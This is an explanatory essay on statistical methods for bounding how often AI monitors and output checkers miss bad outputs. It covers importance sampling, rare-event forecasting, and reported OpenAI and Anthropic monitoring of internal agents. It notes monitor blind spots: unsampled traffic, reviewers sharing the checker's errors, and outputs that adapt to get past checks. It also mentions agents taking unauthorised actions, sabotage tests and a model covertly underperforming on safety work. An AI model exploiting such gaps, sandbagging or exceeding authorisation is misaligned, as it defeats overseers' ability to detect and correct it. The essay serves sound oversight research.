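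A Bonferroni correction should divide the bound's allowed error probability by the number of checkers tested, including any that the report leaves out. Thresholds, prompts and judges also count if the team chose them by looking at the same results. Feng and colleagues say that testers should choose a model judge on separate data or apply this correction.

Lonkar advises setting aside a final test set until the team has chosen a checker. The team can use its first results however it likes to make that choice, then run the chosen checker on 300 fresh items. If the checker misses none, the bound of 0.99% is valid, because the team chose the checker before seeing any of those results.

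## How rare a miss can testing rule out?

For a checker that meets a million bad outputs a year, a bound of 0.99% on the miss rate still allows 9,900 misses. By the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed for a lower bound is about 3 divided by the target rate:

| Target rate | Clean trials for a 95% bound | Outputs to label if 1% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300,000 |
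| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 300 million |

The last column applies when the target is a miss rate. Each trial must then be a bad item, and testers have to label about 100 outputs to find one. At a minute per label, 300 million labels would take one person about 2,500 years of full-time work. Planting errors avoids the search, but somebody has to make 3 million bad items that aren't near-copies. A bound on the undetected-error rate needs fewer labels because every output counts as a trial, good or bad.

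### How much a clean result should change the odds

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model gives harmful responses to 0.1% of harmful requests or only half as many. Kaur measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For no harmful responses to the 520 requests in AdvBench, it is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

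A person who started with even odds should give the higher rate a probability of 44%. One harmful response would instead have given a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raised the probability from 50% to 61%. A model with a 0.1% rate has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses in 520 trials. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the chance is 73%.

One failure is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result when the rates are this low. In a comparison between one rate and half that rate, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of trials. At that rate, the worse model has an even chance of a clean result. The higher rate at this point is 0.133% for 520 trials and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 trials.

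Above the crossing point, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that it provides 1.4 times as much evidence when the rates are 1% and 0.5%. A single failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

If no one can run more than 100,000 trials, then for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result reduces the odds of that rate relative to half that rate by less than half. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than building ever larger benchmarks.

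These figures assume approximately independent trials. If the 520 requests were equivalent to only 274 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the chance of seeing no misses at a 0.1% miss rate would rise from 59% to about 76%. Testers also have to specify what counts as one trial. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a more harmful response than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

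An expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the last, has likewise run only one trial, but that trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that at a 0.1% rate. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. Kaur made up these percentages for illustration. To measure the 90% figure, testers would need models they already know to be unsafe.

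### Making failures common and then reweighting them

Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate from far fewer trials than direct testing. Suppose an AI model gives a bad answer to a certain request 10 times in 100,000, leaking a password in 2 of those answers and giving dangerous instructions in the other 8. Testers build an altered version of the model that leaks the password in 10% of its answers and gives the instructions in 40%.

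They draw 1,000 answers from the altered version and judge each one. Every bad answer gets a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer divided by the probability that the altered version would. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so testers can calculate both figures by multiplying. In this example, all bad answers have a weight of 0.0002. Testers add up the weights of the bad answers and divide by the number of answers drawn:

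500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the correct rate, 1 in 10,000. A plain sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would have contained no bad answers 90% of the time. On average, the weighted estimate is correct for any altered version of the model that can produce every bad answer the original can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method on five small open-weight models. They first showed that it was needed by sampling 10,000 answers to each StrongREJECT request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples.

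To build the altered versions, they took the average difference between a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the activations as the model wrote. Adding a larger multiple of this difference produces more harmful answers but makes the altered version less like the original, so the weights vary more. To limit this, they blended the altered version with the original at each step or switched back to the original after the opening words.

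The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In one case, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is a weak check for failures that rare, because plain sampling drew only 10,000 answers per request. A failure with that probability would appear once on average and not at all 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison and acknowledge that their reference figures are less reliable at very low probabilities.

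Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 1 in a million for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

### Failures that the altered model never produces

Now suppose the altered version leaks the password in half of its answers but gives the dangerous instructions only once in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain about 500 leaks, each with a weight of 0.00004, and no dangerous instructions. The estimate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate. All the observed weights are equal, so the estimate looks very precise.

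About 1% of such samples will include an answer with the dangerous instructions. That answer has a weight of 8, which raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but 99% of testers will get an estimate that is one-fifth of the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Testers often check an importance sample by calculating its effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate. But this check uses only the observed weights, which "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

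Drawing some answers from the original model helps catch failures that the altered version never produces, but no faster than plain sampling does. If 3,000 answers from the original contain no such failures, their combined rate is at most 0.1%. An importance-sampling estimate of 1 in 50,000 doesn't lower that bound.

The method can still save a lot of computing time when the altered version covers the failures well. Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the target event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested events as rare as 1 in a billion, for which plain sampling would need about 100 billion samples for a 10% standard error. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method used less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling, even counting the retraining.

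Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, chosen because the researchers could calculate its true probability in another way. The models were also small. When the event required three words to appear in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient as plain sampling, and it was less efficient for the more common combinations. A harmful answer can take many more forms than a set of three words, so the larger gains may not carry over.

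Sometimes testers can't find a single failure to amplify. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. ARC therefore also tried fitting a statistical distribution to a model's internal activations and extrapolating from it. In its experiments with small models, importance sampling was more accurate than this extrapolation.

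Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. They also compared two methods based on activations. One was more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but the other was better when underestimates were much worse, because it tended to overestimate. The second method is therefore the better choice for someone who needs an upper bound on the risk.

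### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an output must pass through six stages to become a failure, and one in ten gets through each, the failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Testers can estimate each stage from a modest sample by starting from outputs that reached the previous one. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) adds an upper limit on the failure rate that stays valid if testing stops early. For attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards, its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

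The stages can also be points partway through an answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to fail. They copy answers in the rare groups that seem likely to fail and drop some from the common groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. The original model writes all the text, so the estimate is correct on average however they sort the answers. But if a failure begins like an ordinary answer, the method makes few copies of it and can easily miss it.

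### Extrapolating from the worst cases

All these methods look for failures in the system being tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, instead forecasts what will happen with many more requests than anyone has tested. For each test request, it measures the probability that the model gives a harmful response, called the elicitation probability. This probability can be informative even if no sampled response was harmful.

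The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

Testers estimate C and b by fitting a straight line to the ten points on suitable logarithmic scales.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.034% and the single worst has 1.8%. Then −ln Q is 8 for the first and 4 for the second, so a tenfold increase in n halves it. If this pattern continues, −ln Q will be 2 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 14% and 37%.

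Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated up to 100,000 requests for each topic, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in a much larger subset. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

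Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5. That experiment used 10,000 requests, so it is weaker evidence about long extrapolations.

The forecasts for the fixed sentences were too low 34% of the time, so a team should not report such a forecast as a 95% upper bound. The team can still use it as a warning that problems will appear at a larger scale.

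Extrapolation also assumes that the ten worst requests already follow the pattern that holds further out. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this but does not guarantee it for a particular model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings near the surface. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and readings taken above it would give a poor forecast. A risk forecast could be poor for the same reason if a rare type of request works in a completely different way.

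The other main assumption is that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from their failures will violate this assumption. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while large AI services handle billions a day.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen requests, with good results. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set. Most of the unseen requests were therefore rewordings of ones they had already tested, which made the task easier than forecasting real use.

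### Multiplying two bounds

Testers can support a much lower undetected-error rate by bounding its two factors separately. If at most 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, and the checker misses at most 2.6% of bad outputs, then the undetected-error rate is at most

0.0001 × 0.026 = 0.0000026

or 2.6 in a million. The first bound could come from 29,956 random outputs with no bad ones among them, and the second from 3 misses in 300 known bad items.

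If each bound holds with 95% confidence, their product holds with at least 90% confidence, even if the two tests are not independent. Multiplying two 97.5% bounds gives at least 95% confidence. For the same data, the 97.5% bounds are 1.23 in 10,000 and 2.9%, and their product is about 3.6 in a million. Showing the same bound directly would take more than 800,000 random outputs with no undetected errors, instead of about 30,000 outputs and 300 known bad items.

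The saving depends on measuring the miss rate on the same kinds of bad output, in the same proportions, as the system produces in use. Suppose the checker misses 2.6% of leaked passwords but half of all dangerous instructions, and the 300 test items were all leaked passwords. If four-fifths of the real bad outputs are dangerous instructions, as in the earlier example, the overall miss rate is about 41%. The undetected-error rate could then be 41 in a million, 16 times the 2.6 in a million the team claimed.

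This condition is hardest to meet when the product would be most useful. If 30,000 outputs contain no bad ones, the team has no natural bad outputs to test the checker on. It has to plant or provoke errors, and it can't compare these with natural errors because it has never seen any.

Importance sampling can help. Testers can run the checker on the bad outputs of an altered model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted share that the checker passes estimates the miss rate in real use. But if the altered model never produces the dangerous instructions, this estimate will be wrong for the same reason as before.

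A more cautious approach is to test each known kind of bad output separately and use the highest of the resulting bounds. The overall miss rate can't be higher than the miss rate for the worst kind, so the proportions of each kind don't matter. Using several bounds requires no correction, because the highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the worst kind is also too low. With 300 items of each kind and no more than 3 misses for any kind, the 2.6% bound holds for every mixture of those kinds, but it doesn't cover untested kinds.

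Adding a second checker adds a third factor, its miss rate on bad outputs that the first checker passed. Using its miss rate on all bad outputs instead would usually underestimate the rate of undetected errors, because checkers tend to miss the same things. To measure the third factor, testers have to collect bad outputs that got past the first checker and run the second one on them. If the first checker misses 1% of bad outputs, testers need about 30,000 bad outputs to find 300 that it missed.

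## Can counting bound how often an AI monitor or output checker passes a bad output?

If five conditions hold, counting can bound how often a checker passes bad outputs. Testers need a fixed definition of a bad output and a way of labelling outputs that is more reliable than the checker. They must know how likely each output was to be sampled. The sample must contain enough bad outputs that aren't near-copies of one another. The outputs they apply the bound to must resemble the ones they sampled.

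The same conditions apply to any checker, but AI makes some of them harder to meet. The labels often come from another AI model, and users or AI systems may change what they produce once a checker starts blocking it.

### An output checker with no misses in 209 tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their automated checks on finished work by AI agents. Each check replaces a vague requirement with something a program can compute. For example, "the prose is readable" becomes an average of at most 25 words per sentence. The researchers made bad items by damaging work that had passed, and the type of damage determined each item's label before any check ran.

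After repairs, the checks passed none of 209 damaged items. The paper's upper limit on the miss rate is 1.8%, the top of a two-sided Wilson interval. The exact one-sided bound is 1.4%.

The right denominator is 209, because 62 of the 271 test items contained harmless changes, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. Dividing by all 271 would have given a bound of 1.1%. An earlier round of testing used the wrong denominator. In that round, 84 of 233 items were marked as impossible to check, because some checks treated an empty or garbled file as a fault in the checker. These were the hard cases, and leaving them out of the count made the miss rate look perfect.

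Of the 209 items, 171 came from damaging 57 tasks in three crude ways: emptying a file, filling it with blank space or filling it with meaningless text. A check that rejects an empty file will probably reject a blank one too, so the 209 items are not independent trials. Counting each task as one trial raises the bound for this kind of damage to 5.1%.

The other 38 items were subtler edits, written by five AI agents that saw a task's purpose but not its check. Each edit met the task's stated requirement but defeated its purpose. With no misses in 38, the bound for such edits is 7.6%. But these edits had already exposed 16 faults that the researchers then repaired, so this was another rerun of old test items.

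The 14 misses in 60 items with new kinds of damage, described earlier, give an upper bound of about 34%. The first count was higher, at 21 of 67, but the researchers reread all 21 apparent misses and found that seven weren't bad. For example, one task required software tests with no fixed pauses. Deleting the contents of the tests had also deleted the pauses, so the item was mislabeled as bad and the check was right to pass it.

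So the 1.4% applies to damage the researchers had already used to improve the checks. For an unknown mixture of all the kinds they tried, the safe figure is 34%, the highest of the separate bounds.

### A well-measured checker can still miss most errors

Labels are much less of a problem when there is an answer key. Gulati and Wunder had three small open-weight models solve problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and then judge their own answers. The researchers compared two scores for each answer, the probability the model assigned to a "yes" verdict and the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity while it judged. For each score, they sent the lowest-scoring 5% of answers to review.

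| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers | Share of errors flagged by the judge | Share flagged by the probe | Most that a 5% review could flag | Errors among unreviewed answers (probe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26% | 49% | 82% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 31% | 40% | 62% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12% | 23% | 28% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 20% | 25% | 27% | 14.4% |
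| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 46.7% |

The last two columns follow from the others. If half of the answers are wrong, reviewing 5% of all answers can catch at most a tenth of the errors. The probe reached that limit for Llama on MATH, so its 90% miss rate comes from the small review budget, not poor ranking. For Gemma on GSM8K, the limit was 82% of the errors and the probe caught 49%, so better ranking would have caught more.

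Counting works well here because each test contained between 80 and about 2,200 wrong answers and the definition of an error was clear. The probe did poorly on Gemma's GSM8K answers, missing 41 of 80 errors, but that count still gives an upper bound of roughly 61% on its miss rate. The figures exclude unfinished answers and those the researchers couldn't score, which together made up 1,682 of 63,876 records across the study.

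The results did not carry over to other data. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other, and all six probes ranked answers less accurately than probes trained on the target benchmark. The drop was largest for Llama, where a probe trained on MATH ranked a random correct MATH answer above a random wrong one 87% of the time, and a probe trained on GSM8K did so 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In five of the six cases, the model's own verdict was a better guide than the transferred probe.

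The two benchmarks also differed in the numerical precision of the models and the maximum length of an answer, so the study can't show which change made the results worse. Any of these changes is a reason for someone relying on a bound to measure again. Gulati and Wunder recommend testing the probe on labelled answers from the model, task and settings in which people will use it.

### What OpenAI's first counts could support

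A monitor for AI agents reads a trajectory, the record of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions on a task, and flags signs that the agent did something it shouldn't have. It has no answer key to check its judgments against. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports results from the first five months in which OpenAI monitored its own coding agents. The monitor, a language model, examined tens of millions of trajectories. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them prompted by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity outside those tests.

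These figures can't give an upper bound on the miss rate, because nobody had labelled a random sample of the trajectories the monitor passed. OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure the false negative rate on real traffic.

A random sample would have had to be very large. Suppose the monitor passed 20 million trajectories, and people read 3,000 of them and found nothing bad. The false omission rate would be at most 0.1%, so there could be up to 20,000 misses. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been genuine, the miss rate could be as high as 20,000/21,000, or 95%. Lowering that bound to 50% would take about 60,000 clean trajectories, and 10% would take about 540,000. A coding agent's trajectory can also take far longer to read than a chatbot's answer.

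Some trajectories never reached the monitor. OpenAI put these at less than 0.1% of traffic, which could still be nearly 20,000 of 20 million trajectories. Without separate evidence about those trajectories, even a perfect monitor couldn't support a bound below 0.1% on the undetected-error rate for all traffic.

OpenAI also reported a perfect score in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code. If that test had contained 100 independent attempts, the upper bound on the miss rate for such sabotage would be 3%. OpenAI cautioned that the test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real use.

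### Why agreement with employee reports is weak evidence

According to Tarre, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This resembles a test on known bad items, but it includes only items that employees noticed.

In an invented example, agents produce 200 bad trajectories, of which 20 are conspicuous. The monitor flags all 20 and 60 of the other 180. Employees notice and report 10 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor flagged every reported case but missed 120 of the 200 bad trajectories, or 60%. Pólya's formula for two proofreaders would put the number that both missed at zero, because the employees reported nothing that the monitor hadn't flagged.

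The agreement bounds the miss rate for the kinds of incident that employees notice and report. The bound would be 14% with 20 independent reports and 3% with 100. Tarre's account doesn't give the number of reports.

thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a later exception, quoting OpenAI's statement that its researchers first noticed a problem with a newer model's work and that the monitors had not flagged it as misalignment. This shows that people sometimes notice things the monitors miss, but a single case doesn't give a miss rate either.

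### Replaying past incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a test that started from known failures. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model took actions that users had not authorised. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the earlier cases with new safeguards, including a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity.

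The monitor therefore missed no serious actions in the replay, but OpenAI didn't publish how many there were. If there were 20 independent ones, the upper bound on their miss rate would be 14%. If there were 10, it would be 26%. OpenAI notes that a replayed model does not always repeat the same action, so some replays may contain no serious action for the monitor to miss. The number of replays therefore can't be used in place of the number of serious actions.

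The definition of "serious" matters as much as the count. If people rate an action's severity after learning that the monitor missed it, they may be too quick to call it minor. They should rate every unwanted action in the replay without knowing which ones the monitor caught, and only then count the misses at each severity level.

OpenAI had used these failures to design the safeguards, so the replay gives no bound for new kinds of failure. It also leaves out any past failures that nobody noticed.

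OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since it restored access, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor or the users would have detected one.

### A random 5% of unflagged traffic

By October OpenAI had a design much better suited to counting, a four-layer system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer consists of activation probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activity and take little compute to run. A model-based reviewer checks what the probes flag, and if it also finds something suspicious, an agent investigates the case in more detail. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the trajectory with other records.

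The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, NDTV Profit reported. It receives this sample because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

If each unflagged trajectory has a 5% chance of review, the probability that the sample contains none of D bad trajectories is 0.95^D. This is 5.1% when D is 58 and 4.8% when D is 59. If the reviewer finds no bad trajectories in the sample, OpenAI can therefore be 95% confident that the probes passed at most 58 that the reviewer would have recognised as bad. If the reviewer finds three, the limit is about 150.

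These limits do not depend on the amount of traffic, because the sample grows with it. They also hold when misses come in clusters, if OpenAI draws each trajectory separately. If it draws whole sessions or training runs instead, the limit of 58 applies to the number of sessions or runs that contain a recognisable miss.

To calculate the probes' miss rate, OpenAI would also need the number of bad trajectories the probes caught. If they caught 1,000 and the sample was clean, the miss rate for recognisable bad trajectories would be at most 58/1,058, or 5.5%. If they caught only 20, it could be as high as 74%. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. To estimate one, a reader would need to know how many sampled trajectories the reviewer examined, how many were bad, and how many bad ones the probes flagged.

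Anthropic, another AI developer, samples part of its internal traffic at a much lower rate, 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The article also reports that incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations fell within this part of the traffic. If a 0.2% sample turns up no bad trajectories, the traffic could still contain up to about 1,500 recognisable ones, rather than 58. An incident confined to a single trajectory has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

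OpenAI's 5% sample doesn't cover all its traffic either. Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Internal use of Codex, its coding agent, does too. Counting the reviewer's misses on this traffic would require a random sample of what it passed, labelled by something more reliable than the reviewer. OpenAI lists "audits of current internal traffic" among its ways of evaluating the system, and these may include such a sample.

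No sample can cover trajectories that never enter the monitoring system. Testers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, examined an earlier version of the system. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. The reviewed traffic could represent the unreviewed traffic if the gap was random, but it might be a poor guide if the gap was mostly in one kind of session.

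OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors its most advanced models in all internal deployments that use tools, and in most other settings. A bound should state which of these settings it covers.

### Errors that a second model also misses

The limit of 58 counts only bad trajectories that the model-based reviewer would recognise. Suppose the probes leave a million trajectories unflagged, and the reviewer examines 50,000 of them and flags none. If people then read a random 1,000 of the 50,000 and also find nothing bad, their sample alone gives an upper limit of about 3,000 bad trajectories in the million. Claiming 58 instead requires evidence that the reviewer recognises practically every bad trajectory.

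If the share it recognises is known, the limit can allow for it:

| Share of the probes' misses that the reviewer recognises | 95% limit on bad trajectories after a clean 5% sample |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 58 |
| 80% | 73 |
| 10% | about 600 |
| 0% | no limit |

Sending more traffic to the same reviewer doesn't solve this. Reviewing every unflagged trajectory would eliminate sampling error, but the count would still leave out every bad trajectory that the reviewer failed to recognise.

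Both layers could plausibly miss the same error, because developers often build them from similar models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, point out that AI monitors often use the developer's own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators test several claims separately, among them that monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a serious incident, and deserve trust. A random sample with good labels gives direct evidence about whether monitors detect incidents in the traffic they check, but it can't show that they cover every internal deployment.

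A reviewer gives more useful labels if it has information that the checker lacked. The last layer of OpenAI's system compares trajectories with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. A log might show a connection that neither the probes nor the model-based reviewer recognised as a problem. For labelling a sample, such records are probably more useful than another model reading the same text.

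The number of misses that testers find also depends on the reviewer. Diario TI reports that monitors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, though OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. A company that switches to a better reviewer may find more misses even if its first layer is no worse. To compare months before and after the switch, it would have to run both reviewers on the same sample.

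A second model can still be useful as an extra checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when an output must pass two checkers, the pair's miss rate can't be higher than that of either one. This is because every bad output that gets past both has also got past each one. An upper bound on the first checker's miss rate therefore holds for the pair, whether or not their errors are independent. But this is true for a given set of bad outputs, and people or agents may start producing different ones once the second checker is in place.

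### When outputs change in response to the checker

That possibility is the most serious objection to the approach. Suppose 99% of bad outputs are of a common kind that a checker misses 1% of the time, and the other 1% are of an unusual kind that it misses 60% of the time. The overall miss rate is 1.6%. Users who find the common kind blocked may give up or try something else. If the two kinds become equally frequent, the miss rate rises to about 30%, although the checker has not changed.

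This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the checker. In the system that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, an agent whose work fails a check tries again until it passes or runs out of attempts, and most tasks allow ten. If every attempt is bad and each has an independent 1.4% chance of passing, the chance that one gets through is 13%.

Training could have a similar effect on a larger scale. If a model received less reward whenever a monitor flagged it, training would favour any behaviour the monitor missed. OpenAI tries to avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged and keeping the flagged sample in the training data, according to NDTV Profit. This removes the reward for avoiding flags, but users still adapt and companies still replace their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

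Models may also behave differently in tests and in real use. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves thinking about what a test is for, respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. That difference was in the safe direction, but a bound from planted or simulated cases doesn't account for models that behave worse in real use than in tests.

The objection is sound against any bound that people calculate once and apply indefinitely. The best reply is to keep sampling. A random sample of this week's passed outputs gives a bound on this week's false omission rate, even if users or agents have changed their behaviour since last week. The selection has to be unpredictable, and it is safest to make it after the outputs are finished, so that nobody can behave differently in the outputs that reviewers will see.

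Combining several weeks of reviews bounds the average rate more tightly than the rate in any one week. Suppose reviewers examine 300 passed outputs a week for ten weeks and find nothing bad. The average rate of bad outputs over the ten weeks is at most 0.1%, but the rate in the latest week could be as high as 1%, because only 300 of the reviewed outputs come from that week. A team that wants a bound of 0.1% for every week has to read about 3,000 outputs a week.

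Bhardwaj and colleagues draw the same distinction for their running record of checks, calling their anytime-valid interval an audit of the recorded attempts and not a forecast. In their simulations, a nominal 95% interval always contained the average rate for the recorded attempts. It contained the average rate for the wider population of steps only 83% of the time when the record came from one step of a workflow, but more than 99% of the time when it came from 30 steps. A more varied sample therefore helps a bound apply more widely, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

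Even frequent sampling leaves a delay before a new weakness can show up in the bound. If users find a weakness the day after a sample, the old bound stays in use until the next sample, however many misses happen in between. That delay may be acceptable for harms that matter only in large numbers, but a bound on last week's rate gives little protection against a harm that needs to happen only once. A clean 5% sample also can't rule out a single disaster, because it has a 95% chance of leaving out any given bad trajectory.

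A harder problem is that the reviewer may not recognise every miss. If agents or users change their outputs in a way that gets past the checker, the bound will rise as long as the reviewer recognises the new misses in the sample. If the reviewer fails to recognise them too, the true rate will rise without any increase in observed misses. If the share of misses that the reviewer recognises fell from 80% to 10%, the limit in the table above should rise from 73 to about 600, but the sample would not show that the share had fallen.

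Testers can measure the reviewer again with known bad outputs, but those have to include the new kind, which nobody has yet identified. Searching for it can help: OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave, and testers can add any new failure the agents find to the test set. Such a search can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how often it happens in use.

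The remaining evidence comes from sources other than the outputs, such as network logs, complaints or damage that someone traces to its cause. If a miss leaves no trace in any of these and no available reviewer would recognise it, counting can't bound how often such misses happen.
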